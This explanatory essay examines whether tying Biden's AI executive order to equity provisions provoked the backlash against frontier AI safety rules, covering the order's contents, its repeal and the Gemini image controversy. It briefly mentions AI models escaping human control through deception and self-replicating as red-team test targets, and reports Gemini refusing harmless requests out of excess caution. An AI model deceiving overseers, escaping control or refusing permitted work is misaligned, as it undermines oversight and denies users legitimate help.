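# Did tying AI governance to equity provoke the backlash against AI safety rules?

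## The claim, who makes it, and what would show it to be true

US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) covers two kinds of harm that have little in common. One is unequal treatment. Lenders, employers and police forces use software to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, or who is listed as a suspect, and it can treat members of one group worse than everyone else. This is usually called algorithmic discrimination when the treatment is unlawful or unjustified and the group is a protected one. Part of the law on unequal treatment rests on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Equity provisions are the parts of an AI policy that aim to prevent or correct unequal treatment of social groups by AI systems.

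The other kind is catastrophic harm from the most capable models, which specialists call frontier models. A model might give a terrorist working instructions for a biological weapon, or it might come to pursue aims its developers never intended and cannot correct. Frontier safety rules are meant to prevent such harm. They require the developers of these models to take steps such as testing them, reporting to the government, securing them against theft, and publishing safety plans.

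Bundling means putting frontier safety rules and equity provisions in one law, order, institution or public message. Some people who work on AI safety strategy, and a number of conservative critics, say that bundling under President Joe Biden made all AI regulation look like a Democratic project, and that this hurt frontier safety when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Others attribute the backlash to industry lobbying, competition with China, a general preference for deregulation, or new presidents' habit of undoing their predecessors' policies.

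### How "safety" came to cover both

The phrase "AI safety" originally had a narrow meaning. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) traces it to researchers who, about ten years earlier, feared that an advanced AI would develop an agenda hostile to humanity. People who studied biased algorithms belonged to a separate field, AI ethics, and the two groups did not get along especially well. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on extinction risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Some of the most heartfelt criticism came from AI ethics researchers, who thought the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary*, argue that the two sides agreed on more than the quarrel suggested. Even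 so, the quarrel is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two movements were allies drafting a joint programme.

Much of the link between AI safety and equity was made in government documents. Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024) gives the fullest account of how this happened, though a hostile one (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). A law of January 2021 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, to produce a framework for managing AI risks. The framework, published two years later, covers harms to individuals, society and "the planet", sorts bias into three types, and notes that all three can arise without discriminatory intent. Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentions the framework half a dozen times. The White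 House budget office then told federal agencies to write an impact assessment for any use of AI that was either "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", so one procedure served both concerns. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that the mandate of the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration set up to test advanced models, ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills.

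"Responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" were even looser terms, and neither began as a Democratic one. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* points out that Biden's order built on Trump's first-term initiatives to promote trustworthy AI.

Companies also combined safety measures with equity measures. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, developers added "guardrails" to their products, using the same kind of patch to withhold weapons instructions, tone down hate speech and vary the people in generated pictures. Axios reports that when Google's Gemini model drew America's founding fathers as Black, people on the right took such guardrails as proof that the industry's AI was politically correct or "woke". "Woke AI" is the critics' label for AI systems or rules that they say impose progressive views. No statute or federal order had caused Gemini to draw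 the picture that way, so some of the distrust that people now attribute to rules combining safety and equity may have come from companies' products instead.

Not everyone agrees that the broad meaning of safety was new. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that safety work had always been broadly defined and that the British government was changing the definition by narrowing its own AI Safety Institute to technical questions about future systems. As examples of the American approach, she cited youth mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, and said all three had some support in both parties. A policy can be very broad and contain nothing that offends conservatives, so breadth and equity content are separate possible causes of the backlash.

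### Three versions of the claim

People who blame bundling make three different claims. The strongest is that bundling caused the backlash. A weaker one is that the backlash had other causes, but bundling gave opponents material they would otherwise have lacked. The third is a prediction that frontier safety will become partisan if the public comes to associate it with AI ethics.

Dean Ball's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (2024) comes closest to the first version. Ball wrote the essay just after Trump's election victory, when he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a policy research centre. He criticises what he calls "everything is everything" liberalism, the habit of using each government action to advance nearly every priority the party has. For example, a subsidy for semiconductor factories is also used to promote climate policy, racial justice and union jobs. Ball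 thinks this makes the original task harder to finish and turns technical questions into cultural ones, on which the parties can't agree. His main example is the NIST framework, because federal guidance and state bills later cited it, sometimes as a minimum standard for compliance. He contends that this approach had by then turned "a huge swath of Republicans" against AI safety, and he mentions Republican calls to abolish the AI Safety Institute.

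The essay is worth reading but offers little evidence. Ball names no Republican legislator who changed position and cites no poll. He says Republicans distrusted "AI safety" because it looked like a progressive cultural cause and because it looked like another attempt at censorship by large technology companies. Only the first reason concerns equity provisions. He also expected the new administration to be sceptical of regulation generally. A month later, in Lee's *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era* (2024), a podcast that Ball co-hosted, he said that Washington as a whole had grown more sceptical of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something close to it), Democrats perhaps slightly less so. He said the effect was "kind of doubled" for Republicans because the Biden administration had "overloaded" the term with anti-discrimination. This suggests that even Ball does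 not hold the first version of the claim in its pure form, since he describes the link to anti-discrimination as adding to a scepticism that both parties shared, not creating it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay makes much the same case, in places almost word for word, and uses the same passages from the framework, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent source.

The second version has an earlier and better-known source. In March 2024, ten months before the repeal, Albergotti, then technology editor of the news site Semafor, concluded that lumping the risks together "exposes them to toxic political discourse" and makes efforts to address them less likely to succeed. Some prominent people shared his concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the most widely known advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, told him that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different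 risks" and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, asked for more precise terms. Mike Solana, a venture capital executive and frequent critic of content moderation, said that people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" gained from the confusion. Yudkowsky also guessed that scholars of AI bias were stretching the word to stop work on extinction, but the article gives no evidence for this.

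AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) falls between the second and third versions of the claim. AE Studio researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and its staff had spent months pitching the subject to Republican lawmakers. They complain that the left has too often conflated existential risk with bias. They also warn that the right "risks dismissing" all safety concerns as "woke AI" posturing, without saying it already does. They add that five Democrats and no Republicans had recently signed a letter to OpenAI about its safety procedures, and they suspect that the same letter would have drawn both parties six to eight months earlier. If they are right, the split dates to 2024, when Biden's order was already in force.

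The third version circulates mainly among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies many of the people in AI safety. In online discussions of strategy, some of them say that AI ethics is widely seen as a left-wing cause and that association with it is one of the likelier ways for AI safety to become politicised. They advise a neutral relationship with AI ethics, neither merging with it nor being hostile to it. But they also tend to assume that safety has so far mostly escaped party conflict, so they cannot consistently believe that bundling it with ethics has already drawn it into that conflict. These discussions, which have had a small audience, therefore support only the forecast that bundling could politicise safety.

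People who make the claim often support it with a comparison to climate policy. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, published in July 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, sets out the comparison at length. It argues that climate campaigners had as universal a message as anyone could want, saving the planet for our children, and the issue still split the parties. It gives three reasons. First, carbon taxes and drilling restrictions threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions making climate look like a left-wing hobby. Second, the remedies (regulation, international coordination, limits on industry) resembled things the left already wanted. Only the third concerns the movement's own conduct. Activists weighed in on one unrelated cause after another, which sceptical Republicans took as confirmation of the fossil fuel lobby's message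 that climate was part of a package.

Applied to AI, this supports the second version and counts against the first. On this account, threatened companies start the fight, and the movement's other causes help them win. The analogy is also too weak to support the case against equity provisions that some people use it to make. Its "second causes" are things like housing, immigration and the Middle East, which have nothing to do with AI. But algorithmic discrimination is a harm done by AI systems, so a legislator writing an AI bill has an obvious reason to consider it. One reader objected that the history is too simple, since right-wing movements can have environmental aims too. The author is not a known figure in the field, and another reader congratulated them on a first post.

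### Five steps, and what would test them

The first version is a causal claim, and it holds only if each of these statements is true:

1. Policymakers bundled frontier safety rules with equity provisions.
2. Opponents read the bundle as partisan.
3. That reading, and not something else, drove the repeal of Biden's order.
4. Frontier policy came out worse.
5. Unbundled rules would have fared better.

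Someone who gave each of the chain's five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones happened, would give the whole chain only about a 33 percent chance. The second version requires the first two steps and a weaker third, that the partisan reading made repeal easier or less politically risky. The forecast could be true even if none of these steps has happened yet.

The first step can be checked by reading the documents. It is supported where one instrument imposes both safety and equity duties, especially if an official could not have removed one without rewriting the other, and weakened where the two are separate provisions under a common title. There is evidence of both. The budget office tied the duties together in the stronger sense by using a single assessment procedure. But the Foundation for American Innovation, though alarmed, calls the order's reporting duty on developers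 of the largest models "modest" and directs its criticism at the bias guidance. At the state level, it distinguishes California's SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, from bills in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia about discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring. Those bills had different sponsors from SB 1047, although Ball says that SB 1047 also drew on the NIST framework.

For the second step, the best evidence would be attacks from before the repeal, by influential people, that condemn frontier safety because of the equity content around it. Attacks that would read the same with the equity content deleted count against this step. Some attacks are hard to classify. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), an article in a conservative magazine, treats the AI Safety Institute as partisan. But it objects in part to the institute's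 appointment of Paul Christiano, whom it describes as a leader of effective altruism. Christiano works on catastrophic risk, so this objection arose from frontier safety itself. Equity was also only one of several possible partisan cues, which is political scientists' term for signals, such as a sponsor or a phrase, from which people infer which party a policy belongs to. Biden's signature was another, and the make-up of the field may have been a third: in a survey by AE Studio, over 98 percent of effective altruists and alignment researchers identified as something other than conservative.

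Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Brookings reports that Trump said Biden's focus on equity established "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology" and meant the end of AI development. Trump signed the repeal, so this is direct testimony, but politicians give reasons that please their audience, and even a sincere reason may not have been decisive. If lobbying or a general dislike of regulation would have ended the order anyway, then equity did not cause the repeal, even if opponents hated it. Records of what officials said in private would settle a lot. Without them, the best evidence is which parts of the order an administration keeps. If officials objected only to equity, they would cut the equity language and keep the reporting duties, whereas a general objection to regulation would lead them to drop both.

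The evidence so far is mixed. One of Trump's first acts was to revoke the whole order, including its reporting duties. Six months later the White House proposed deleting references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from federal safety frameworks, according to the International Center for Law and Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real*, which nonetheless puts the race with China at the centre of the administration's move to deregulate. Jon Askonas, a politics professor with good connections among Washington conservatives, told Lee before the inauguration that someone like JD Vance would rank China first among the threats from AI, then censorship, then economic effects, with "AI safety" somewhere further down. Censorship is close to the "woke AI" complaint, but Askonas did not list equity provisions themselves. The AI Now Institute, which comes from the AI ethics side, stresses that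 companies that spent 2023 calling themselves pro-regulation changed their position as power shifted.

The word "worse" in the fourth step needs a baseline. Lost duties, a smaller testing body or blocked state laws would support the claim, and replacement rules of equal strength would count against it. But the fair comparison is with the frontier policy that would have existed without any bundling, and that might have been less than Biden delivered. Ball himself quotes an argument that Democratic leaders hold together a coalition of social groups by offering each of them specific policies. If so, the equity provisions may have been necessary to get an order at all. The damage may also be shallower than the rhetoric suggests. AE Studio's staff found Republican staffers quite receptive once they had taken the time to explain the technology, though the company was also promoting the kind of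 research it does. A spokesman for the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that by April 2026 Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed one declaration of AI policy priorities. Endorsing a statement takes less commitment than voting for a bill, but those four would not all have endorsed it if the issue were thoroughly partisan.

Nobody can observe the fifth step directly, because it concerns rules that did not exist. The nearest substitute is to compare how Republicans treated rules with different amounts of equity content. SB 1047 had a narrow purpose and still failed, but Gavin Newsom, the governor who vetoed it, is a Democrat, so its failure is little evidence either way about a Republican backlash. After the repeal, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" and other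 regulation through Democratic states, as 404 Media reports. The remark may show that opponents will apply the label to any rule whatever its contents, in which case leaving equity out would not have helped. Or it may show that the earlier bundling had discredited every later rule in opponents' eyes. Rules with no equity content could separate these two readings only if their opponents had no earlier bundle in mind, and such rules are hard to find in American politics after 2023.

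Britain comes closer, since on Nelson's account its government kept to a narrow, technical idea of safety from the start. Yet the international summits that began there in November 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit" by early 2025, when Vance told the Paris meeting that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, mentions changes of government, competing priorities and a growing sense of competition over AI as possible reasons. All of these could apply even if the rules contained nothing about equity, although Vance's remark may well have reflected his objections to the Biden administration's version.

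## Biden's 2023 executive order and its repeal

People who blame the backlash on tying AI governance to equity usually point to Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can use existing legal powers but can't create new ones, and the next president can revoke it. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long. Its eight policy sections cover safety, innovation, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

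### The duty on developers

Section 4.2, which contains the main frontier safety rule, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks, none of which concerns discrimination, are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

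Companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected both against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Since it is hard to know in advance what a model will be good at, the order also set numerical thresholds for Commerce to use until it wrote its own. The order covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, with the threshold set at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at its full theoretical capacity, a cluster of that size would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model that reached the general threshold. Training would take longer in practice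 because real clusters run well below their theoretical capacity.

Biden drew his legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. A second reporting duty, based on a separate law about economic emergencies, would have required American cloud computing companies to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

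These were only reporting requirements, so a company could have told the government that its model had done badly on a safety test and still released the model the next day.

### The equity section, and how much of the order it took up

Section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", gave instructions to federal agencies, not AI developers, mostly to apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. The attorney general had to bring together the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days, and had a year to write a report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department had to explain how fair-housing law applies to tenant-screening software. The order also "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider making the firms they oversee check their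 underwriting models for "bias or disparities affecting protected groups", which comes close to a disparate impact standard.

Safety takes up much more of the order than equity does. Section 4, on safety and security, runs to about eight and a half pages, nearly a quarter of the order, while section 7, on equity and civil rights, runs to about three, less than a tenth. But much of section 4 covers other matters, such as labelling AI-generated pictures, and the reporting duty on frontier developers and owners of large computing clusters fills only about a page.

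Counting the order's requirements makes safety and equity look more evenly weighted. In *By the Numbers* (2023), researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found 150 separate requirements. Safety standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and weapons of mass destruction together accounted for 23, or 15 percent. The two largest single policy issues on the researchers' list were hiring AI specialists into government, and equity and civil rights. The researchers warn that raw counts treat small and large tasks alike. They also found that 90 percent of the requirements in the safety section had fixed deadlines, compared with 64 percent in the civil rights section, so the administration seems to have treated safety as more urgent.

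Equity also appears outside section 7. Agencies had to follow the order's eight guiding principles "as appropriate" in everything they did under it, and one principle is that AI policy must be consistent with the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". The section on innovation mentions an "equitable clean energy economy", and the section on consumers and patients calls for "equity principles" in health software. The order also gave the director of the White House's Gender Policy Council a seat on the new AI council. Opponents could easily find passages to cite as evidence of a progressive agenda.

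The bundling claim depends more on whether equity was part of the frontier safety rule itself, and for the most part it was not. Biden's lawyers could have deleted section 7, on equity, without changing a word of section 4.2, which contains the frontier rule. The one link is in the definition of red-teaming, which gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws that testers look for. Developers had to report the results of tests based on guidance that NIST had yet to write, so NIST could have added discrimination testing to the frontier reports. Until then, the order required the results to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

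The connection is closer in the rules for critical infrastructure. The order cites NIST's risk management framework, Ball's main example, as a step towards equity, in the same sentence as an earlier Biden order on racial equity. It then directs the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, and other officials to take steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory. This is bundling in the stronger sense, since the framework serves both equity and safety, but the burden would have fallen on infrastructure operators, not on developers of frontier models.

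The White House presented all of this as one package. Its fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists safety standards, privacy, equity and civil rights, consumers, workers, innovation and world leadership in a single sentence near the top. Safety comes first in both documents, with six items in the fact sheet. Equity, with three, moves up from fourth in the order to third, and innovation drops from second to sixth. Far more people probably read the fact sheet than the order, so this presentation may have shaped the order's reputation more than anything in section 7 did. The administration could have published a separate fact sheet on frontier models without dropping any equity provisions.

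### What opponents objected to

Reactions in conservative media varied. The Blaze's news item *Biden's AI executive order issues sweeping regulations to strengthen safety, advance 'equity'* mostly summarises the White House fact sheet. Its one sign of disapproval is the quotation marks around "equity" in the headline. Because it followed the fact sheet so closely, the site's conservative readers learned about safety tests and equity as parts of the same announcement.

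The Federalist attacked the order within about a week of the signing. *Biden's AI Executive Order Accelerates Leftist Domination Of New Technology* calls the equity section, section 7, the "most notable" part of the order and predicts that the government will "strong-arm AI companies" into building critical race theory into their models. Section 7 gives the government no power to do that. The closest provision is in section 10, which directed the budget office to recommend that agencies test the generative AI they use for discriminatory outputs and many other faults.

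The same article is much milder about safety. It says the reporting rules will probably slow technical progress but adds that a slower, more measured approach may be advisable. It quotes Jon Schweppe, policy director of the American Principles Project, a socially conservative advocacy group, who said that "stifling 'innovation' shouldn't be the main concern" and that companies should be very cautious. Schweppe wanted Congress to make AI developers legally liable for what their systems do, which could have cost them far more than filing reports. He objected to giving the job to "government bureaucrats" with a political agenda at a time when he thought many progressives valued censorship above everything else.

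This is good evidence for the second step of the claim, that opponents saw the bundle as partisan. Schweppe, a conservative, shared the worry about reckless development but distrusted the order because of the people who would run it. However, his complaint was about officials and censorship, and he might have made it about any scheme run by Biden's agencies, even one without an equity section.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected on different grounds. In R Street's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*, which collects his remarks from 2023, he criticises the order's "broad and quite amorphous calls for expanded government oversight" and says the administration seems ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI". He feared that American technology policy would become like Europe's. The back-door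 complaint has some basis, since the order tells officials to consider making the infrastructure guidelines mandatory. His remarks don't mention equity, and his objections would still apply if the order hadn't included it.

The Washington Examiner reported in 2024 that other critics thought the order too strict and feared it would cost the United States its lead over countries such as China. Some Republicans in Congress also disputed the use of the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI companies. The order used the act only for section 4.2, which contains the frontier safety rule, so removing the equity provisions would not have answered that objection.

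By July 2024 the Republican Party had merged the two complaints. Its election platform promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump had begun to signal on the campaign trail that he would scrap it, according to Fortune (2024). The platform mentions innovation before ideology, but that is weak evidence that innovation mattered more to the party. The platform does show that the party's leaders thought the charge of left-wing ideas was worth making to voters, though not that they would have kept the order if they could not have made that charge.

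The clearest case of someone condemning frontier safety along with equity came after Trump's victory. In The Blaze's *Trump’s AI vision*, Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, complained that the order had sections on "equity, climate change, and hypothetical existential risks". He wanted Trump to begin by outlawing a list of aims the order had promoted, including "AI safety", equity, climate and "algorithmic justice", along with the audits and nonprofits that served them. He also extended the worry about "woke AI" to frontier testing. He was suspicious of the AI Safety Institute's agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic because the institute had not said what changes it recommended or whether they affected the models' political leanings.

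Chau's factual case is weaker than he makes it sound. He says the order influenced Google's Gemini and that Google openly stated it was following the order's requirements. But the order has no requirement about the people in generated pictures, and one of the documents he relies on, a Google paper from early 2023, was published months before the order. He also calls existential risks "hypothetical" in his opening paragraph, so he would probably have opposed rules to address them even in a separate document.

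### The repeal

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as part of a list rather than in a separate order. The repeal is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the US Code reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack. Biden's AI order was the 59th item on the list, counting from (a) to (z), (aa) to (zz), and (aaa) to (ggg).

Three days later, Trump signed an order about AI alone, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its opening section says the United States must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Supporters of the bundling claim can fairly cite this as formal language, but it is part of the order's statement of purpose. The instructions to officials, in section 5 of the Federal Register (2025) version, told three of Trump's advisers to review everything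 agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with a policy of promoting America's "global AI dominance". Officials could use that test to scrap an anti-bias memo or a safety rule, and the wording doesn't make either more vulnerable than the other.

Trump's instructions to the White House budget office point more directly at equity. He gave the office 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use AI. Biden's order had told the office to include "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination" among the minimum precautions for uses that affected people's rights or safety. So Trump singled out the document in which the previous administration had most closely tied safety to equity. However, the guidance covered the government's own use of AI and put no duties on frontier developers.

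The immediate losses for frontier safety were smaller than the word "repeal" suggests. The table covers the order's main products one by one, based on *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards.

| Measure | Position when Trump took office | Effect of his first week |
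|---|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers and owners of large clusters | Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 but issued no final one | The order behind the rule was gone, and a general freeze on regulations halted the proposal |
| Reports on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services | Commerce had proposed a rule in January 2024 but issued no final one | The same freeze halted it |
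| AI Safety Institute | At work under the Commerce Department's own legal powers | It survived, without the order's backing |
| NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI | Published | It stayed available |
| Memorandum on AI in national security | Issued | It stayed in place, pending review |
| Safety commitments by sixteen AI companies | Voluntary | No legal change |

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute the day after Biden signed the order, but the order did not create the institute, and repealing the order did not abolish it. The institute's later renaming was a separate decision. ARI expected at least a change of name and hoped the institute would continue. It had a stake in the outcome because it had led a coalition of more than 45 companies and other organisations that wanted Congress to establish the institute in law.

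Much of the order's other work was already finished when Trump revoked it, almost fifteen months after the signing. Of the requirements with deadlines, 94 percent had fallen due within the first year. How much the agencies did is less certain. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm only 49 of the 69 requirements that were due within 180 days and that the White House said it had met. Repealing an order mainly stops work that is unfinished or meant to continue, and does not unpublish reports or guidelines. The reporting duty on developers was both unfinished and meant to continue.

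Commerce did not propose its frontier reporting rule until September 2024. Had it finished the rule that summer, Trump would have found it harder to remove, even if his supporters thought it "woke". A president can revoke an order immediately, but an agency normally has to go through a whole new rulemaking to undo a final rule. Defense One (2024) reported in July 2024 that Biden's order had already led to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI. So when Trump took office, at least one equity measure had firmer legal protection than the frontier reporting duty.

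### Would Trump have revoked it anyway?

The simplest alternative explanation is that new presidents cancel their predecessors' orders, and any bulk reversal would have included this one. Its position, 59th on the list, fits that explanation well. Within weeks of the signing, the Stanford researchers suggested that the tight deadlines might reflect a wish to get as much done as possible before a change of president.

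Biden had signed another AI order on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, about data centres and the energy to run them. Trump left it in force on his first day. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, written the next morning for the legal site Lawfare, suggested that this was because Trump wanted the AI sector to grow. If he was right, Trump's staff were choosing between Biden's AI orders according to whether they helped the industry build. This is evidence that they didn't revoke Biden's orders automatically, but it does little to support the bundling claim, because a preference for growth would have been reason enough to revoke a reporting duty even without any equity provisions nearby. Comparing only two orders can't settle the question, especially when they differed in almost every respect.

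Biden's record is another reason to doubt that new presidents automatically reverse their predecessors' orders. He kept at least two of Trump's and built on them. Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government had given agencies a set of responsibilities, which Biden assigned to the chief AI officers he told each agency to appoint. The proposed rule on foreign cloud customers originated in an order on cyberattacks that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. According to ARI, Michael Kratsios, whom Trump chose in 2025 to run the White House science office, had helped write an order that Biden's order built on.

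The parts of Biden's order that came from Trump were mainly the management of AI inside government and the checks on foreign users of cloud services. Biden added a reporting duty on American developers and an equity section, which drew on his own order on racial equity and his Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Republicans did not attack the parts that came from Trump, so the overlap gives only limited support to some people's argument that the order's contents could not have been the problem. It also doesn't show which of the two additions Republicans minded more.

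Still, a Democratic order that put new duties on AI companies was at serious risk of repeal from the day Trump won, and a version without section 7 would probably have been in the bulk list too. Equity made the order easier to attack and may have helped get the promise to revoke it into the party platform. That is the second version of the claim, and the evidence from the repeal supports it much better than the first. Even Ball, who blames the equity agenda for a lot, did not think the promise showed what Republicans would do about frontier safety. He wrote *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* partly for readers who had taken the promise as a sign that Republicans would do nothing.

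### Acting without Republicans

Thierer offers another explanation, that the backlash was against how Biden made the policy rather than what it contained. When the GOP platform came out, he said in R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that the order had "quickly politicized this issue" and "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". He thought the White House should have worked with Congress first. In R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he calls the platform a backlash against an attempt to "make AI laws by executive decree". Thierer also opposed the order's substance, so he isn't a neutral judge of its procedure, and he names no bill that was close to passing.

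Some advocates of AI safety rules, who wanted the order's frontier duties to succeed, have reached a similar view. They argue that no one should have pushed for a policy that only one party had endorsed, and that advocates should have insisted from the start on Republican co-sponsors, which an executive order can't have. In their view, going around Congress annoyed legislators whose votes a stronger law would later need. It also achieved only a modest amount, since the order would not have stopped a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests. They attribute Republican opposition mostly to a dislike of regulation and a wish to reject whatever Biden had done. One of these advocates says that even in 2025 Republican staffers were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to hear the new administration's position.

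Many people in the field thought in 2023 that Congress would not pass anything significant for years, and that rules were needed sooner. The order made safety testing more prominent inside the companies and got politicians used to the idea that government might oversee the training of a model and not just its sale. A company that must report bad results has a reason to avoid them, even if it faces no further penalty.

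Trump's own conduct is evidence against the procedural explanation. Three days after revoking Biden's executive order, he replaced it with another, whereas a president who objected to making AI policy by decree would have gone to Congress. Thierer and some members of Congress may well have objected to the procedure, but it can't have been Trump's motive. The procedure could still have mattered indirectly. If several Republican senators had publicly backed the reporting duty, revoking it would have caused a quarrel within the party.

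The order's procedure and content are also harder to separate than either side acknowledges. Republican co-sponsors of a bill would very likely have demanded that its equity provisions be cut back or removed. Biden needed no Republican votes for an executive order, so his staff had no reason to trim it. Acting alone therefore partly explains why the order combined equity with safety. The order's repeal can't show how a bipartisan law combining the two would have fared, or a narrower order from a Democratic president.

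## The campaign against "woke AI" and federal standards

In February 2024, less than four months after Biden's order, Google's Gemini chatbot gave critics of "woke AI" their best-known example. Gizmodo (2024) reported that the chatbot's image generator, added at the start of the month, produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. On February 22, Google stopped it from making any pictures of people.

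Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had built the feature on an image model called Imagen 2 and tuned it to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. Because Gemini has users all over the world, the company also wanted someone who asked for football players, or for a person walking a dog, to see a range of people. The fault arose, Raghavan wrote, because Google had not allowed for requests where a range of people would be plainly wrong, and because the model had become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

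This is a company's account of its own embarrassment, and it leaves out who made the decisions. But Raghavan gives a commercial reason for the tuning and mentions no law, regulator or government request.

The pictures quickly became a political issue. According to a wire report in Eastern Mirror (2024), Elon Musk, whose own AI company is a competitor, accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and an Indian minister thought the chatbot might have violated his country's information technology laws. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images often downplayed or ignored white people. Seventeen months later, Trump used the episode to justify an executive order.

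No rule required Google to vary the people in its pictures, and it would have had the same commercial reason to do so if Biden had never signed his order. Its decision therefore can't show that regulation caused a backlash.

Supporters of the bundling claim can still draw on the Gemini episode. The pictures gave people a vivid idea of what "responsible AI" might mean in practice, and an order promising both safety tests and equity may have looked worse to them afterwards. On this account, Google caused the offence, and the government spread it to safety rules by regularly discussing safety and equity together. That is plausible, but The Federalist was already accusing the government of planning to force critical race theory into AI models in the autumn of 2023, before Gemini could generate images of people. Opponents didn't need Gemini to see Biden's order as partisan, although it probably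 gave them an example that voters could grasp more easily than section 7. The episode also involved no frontier safety rule, and someone furious about the Viking images could still want the government to check whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

### What the government may buy

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. The order directs federal agencies to buy only large language models (systems that generate text, such as the ones behind chatbots) whose developers followed two principles.

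One principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The other, "ideological neutrality", requires that models not manipulate their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

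The order's definitions section doesn't define "ideological" or "bias." The closest the order comes is a list, in its opening statement of purpose, of what DEI includes in the context of AI. Most people would object to some items on the list, such as suppressing facts about race or sex, or discriminating on the basis of either. Others are ideas, such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, which the order counts as DEI when a developer incorporates them into a model. If a model accurately tells a user that a hiring program rejected Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, an official could call that either truth-seeking or DEI, and the order gives little guidance on which to choose. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press argues that the policy redefines neutrality through a political lens rather than achieving it.

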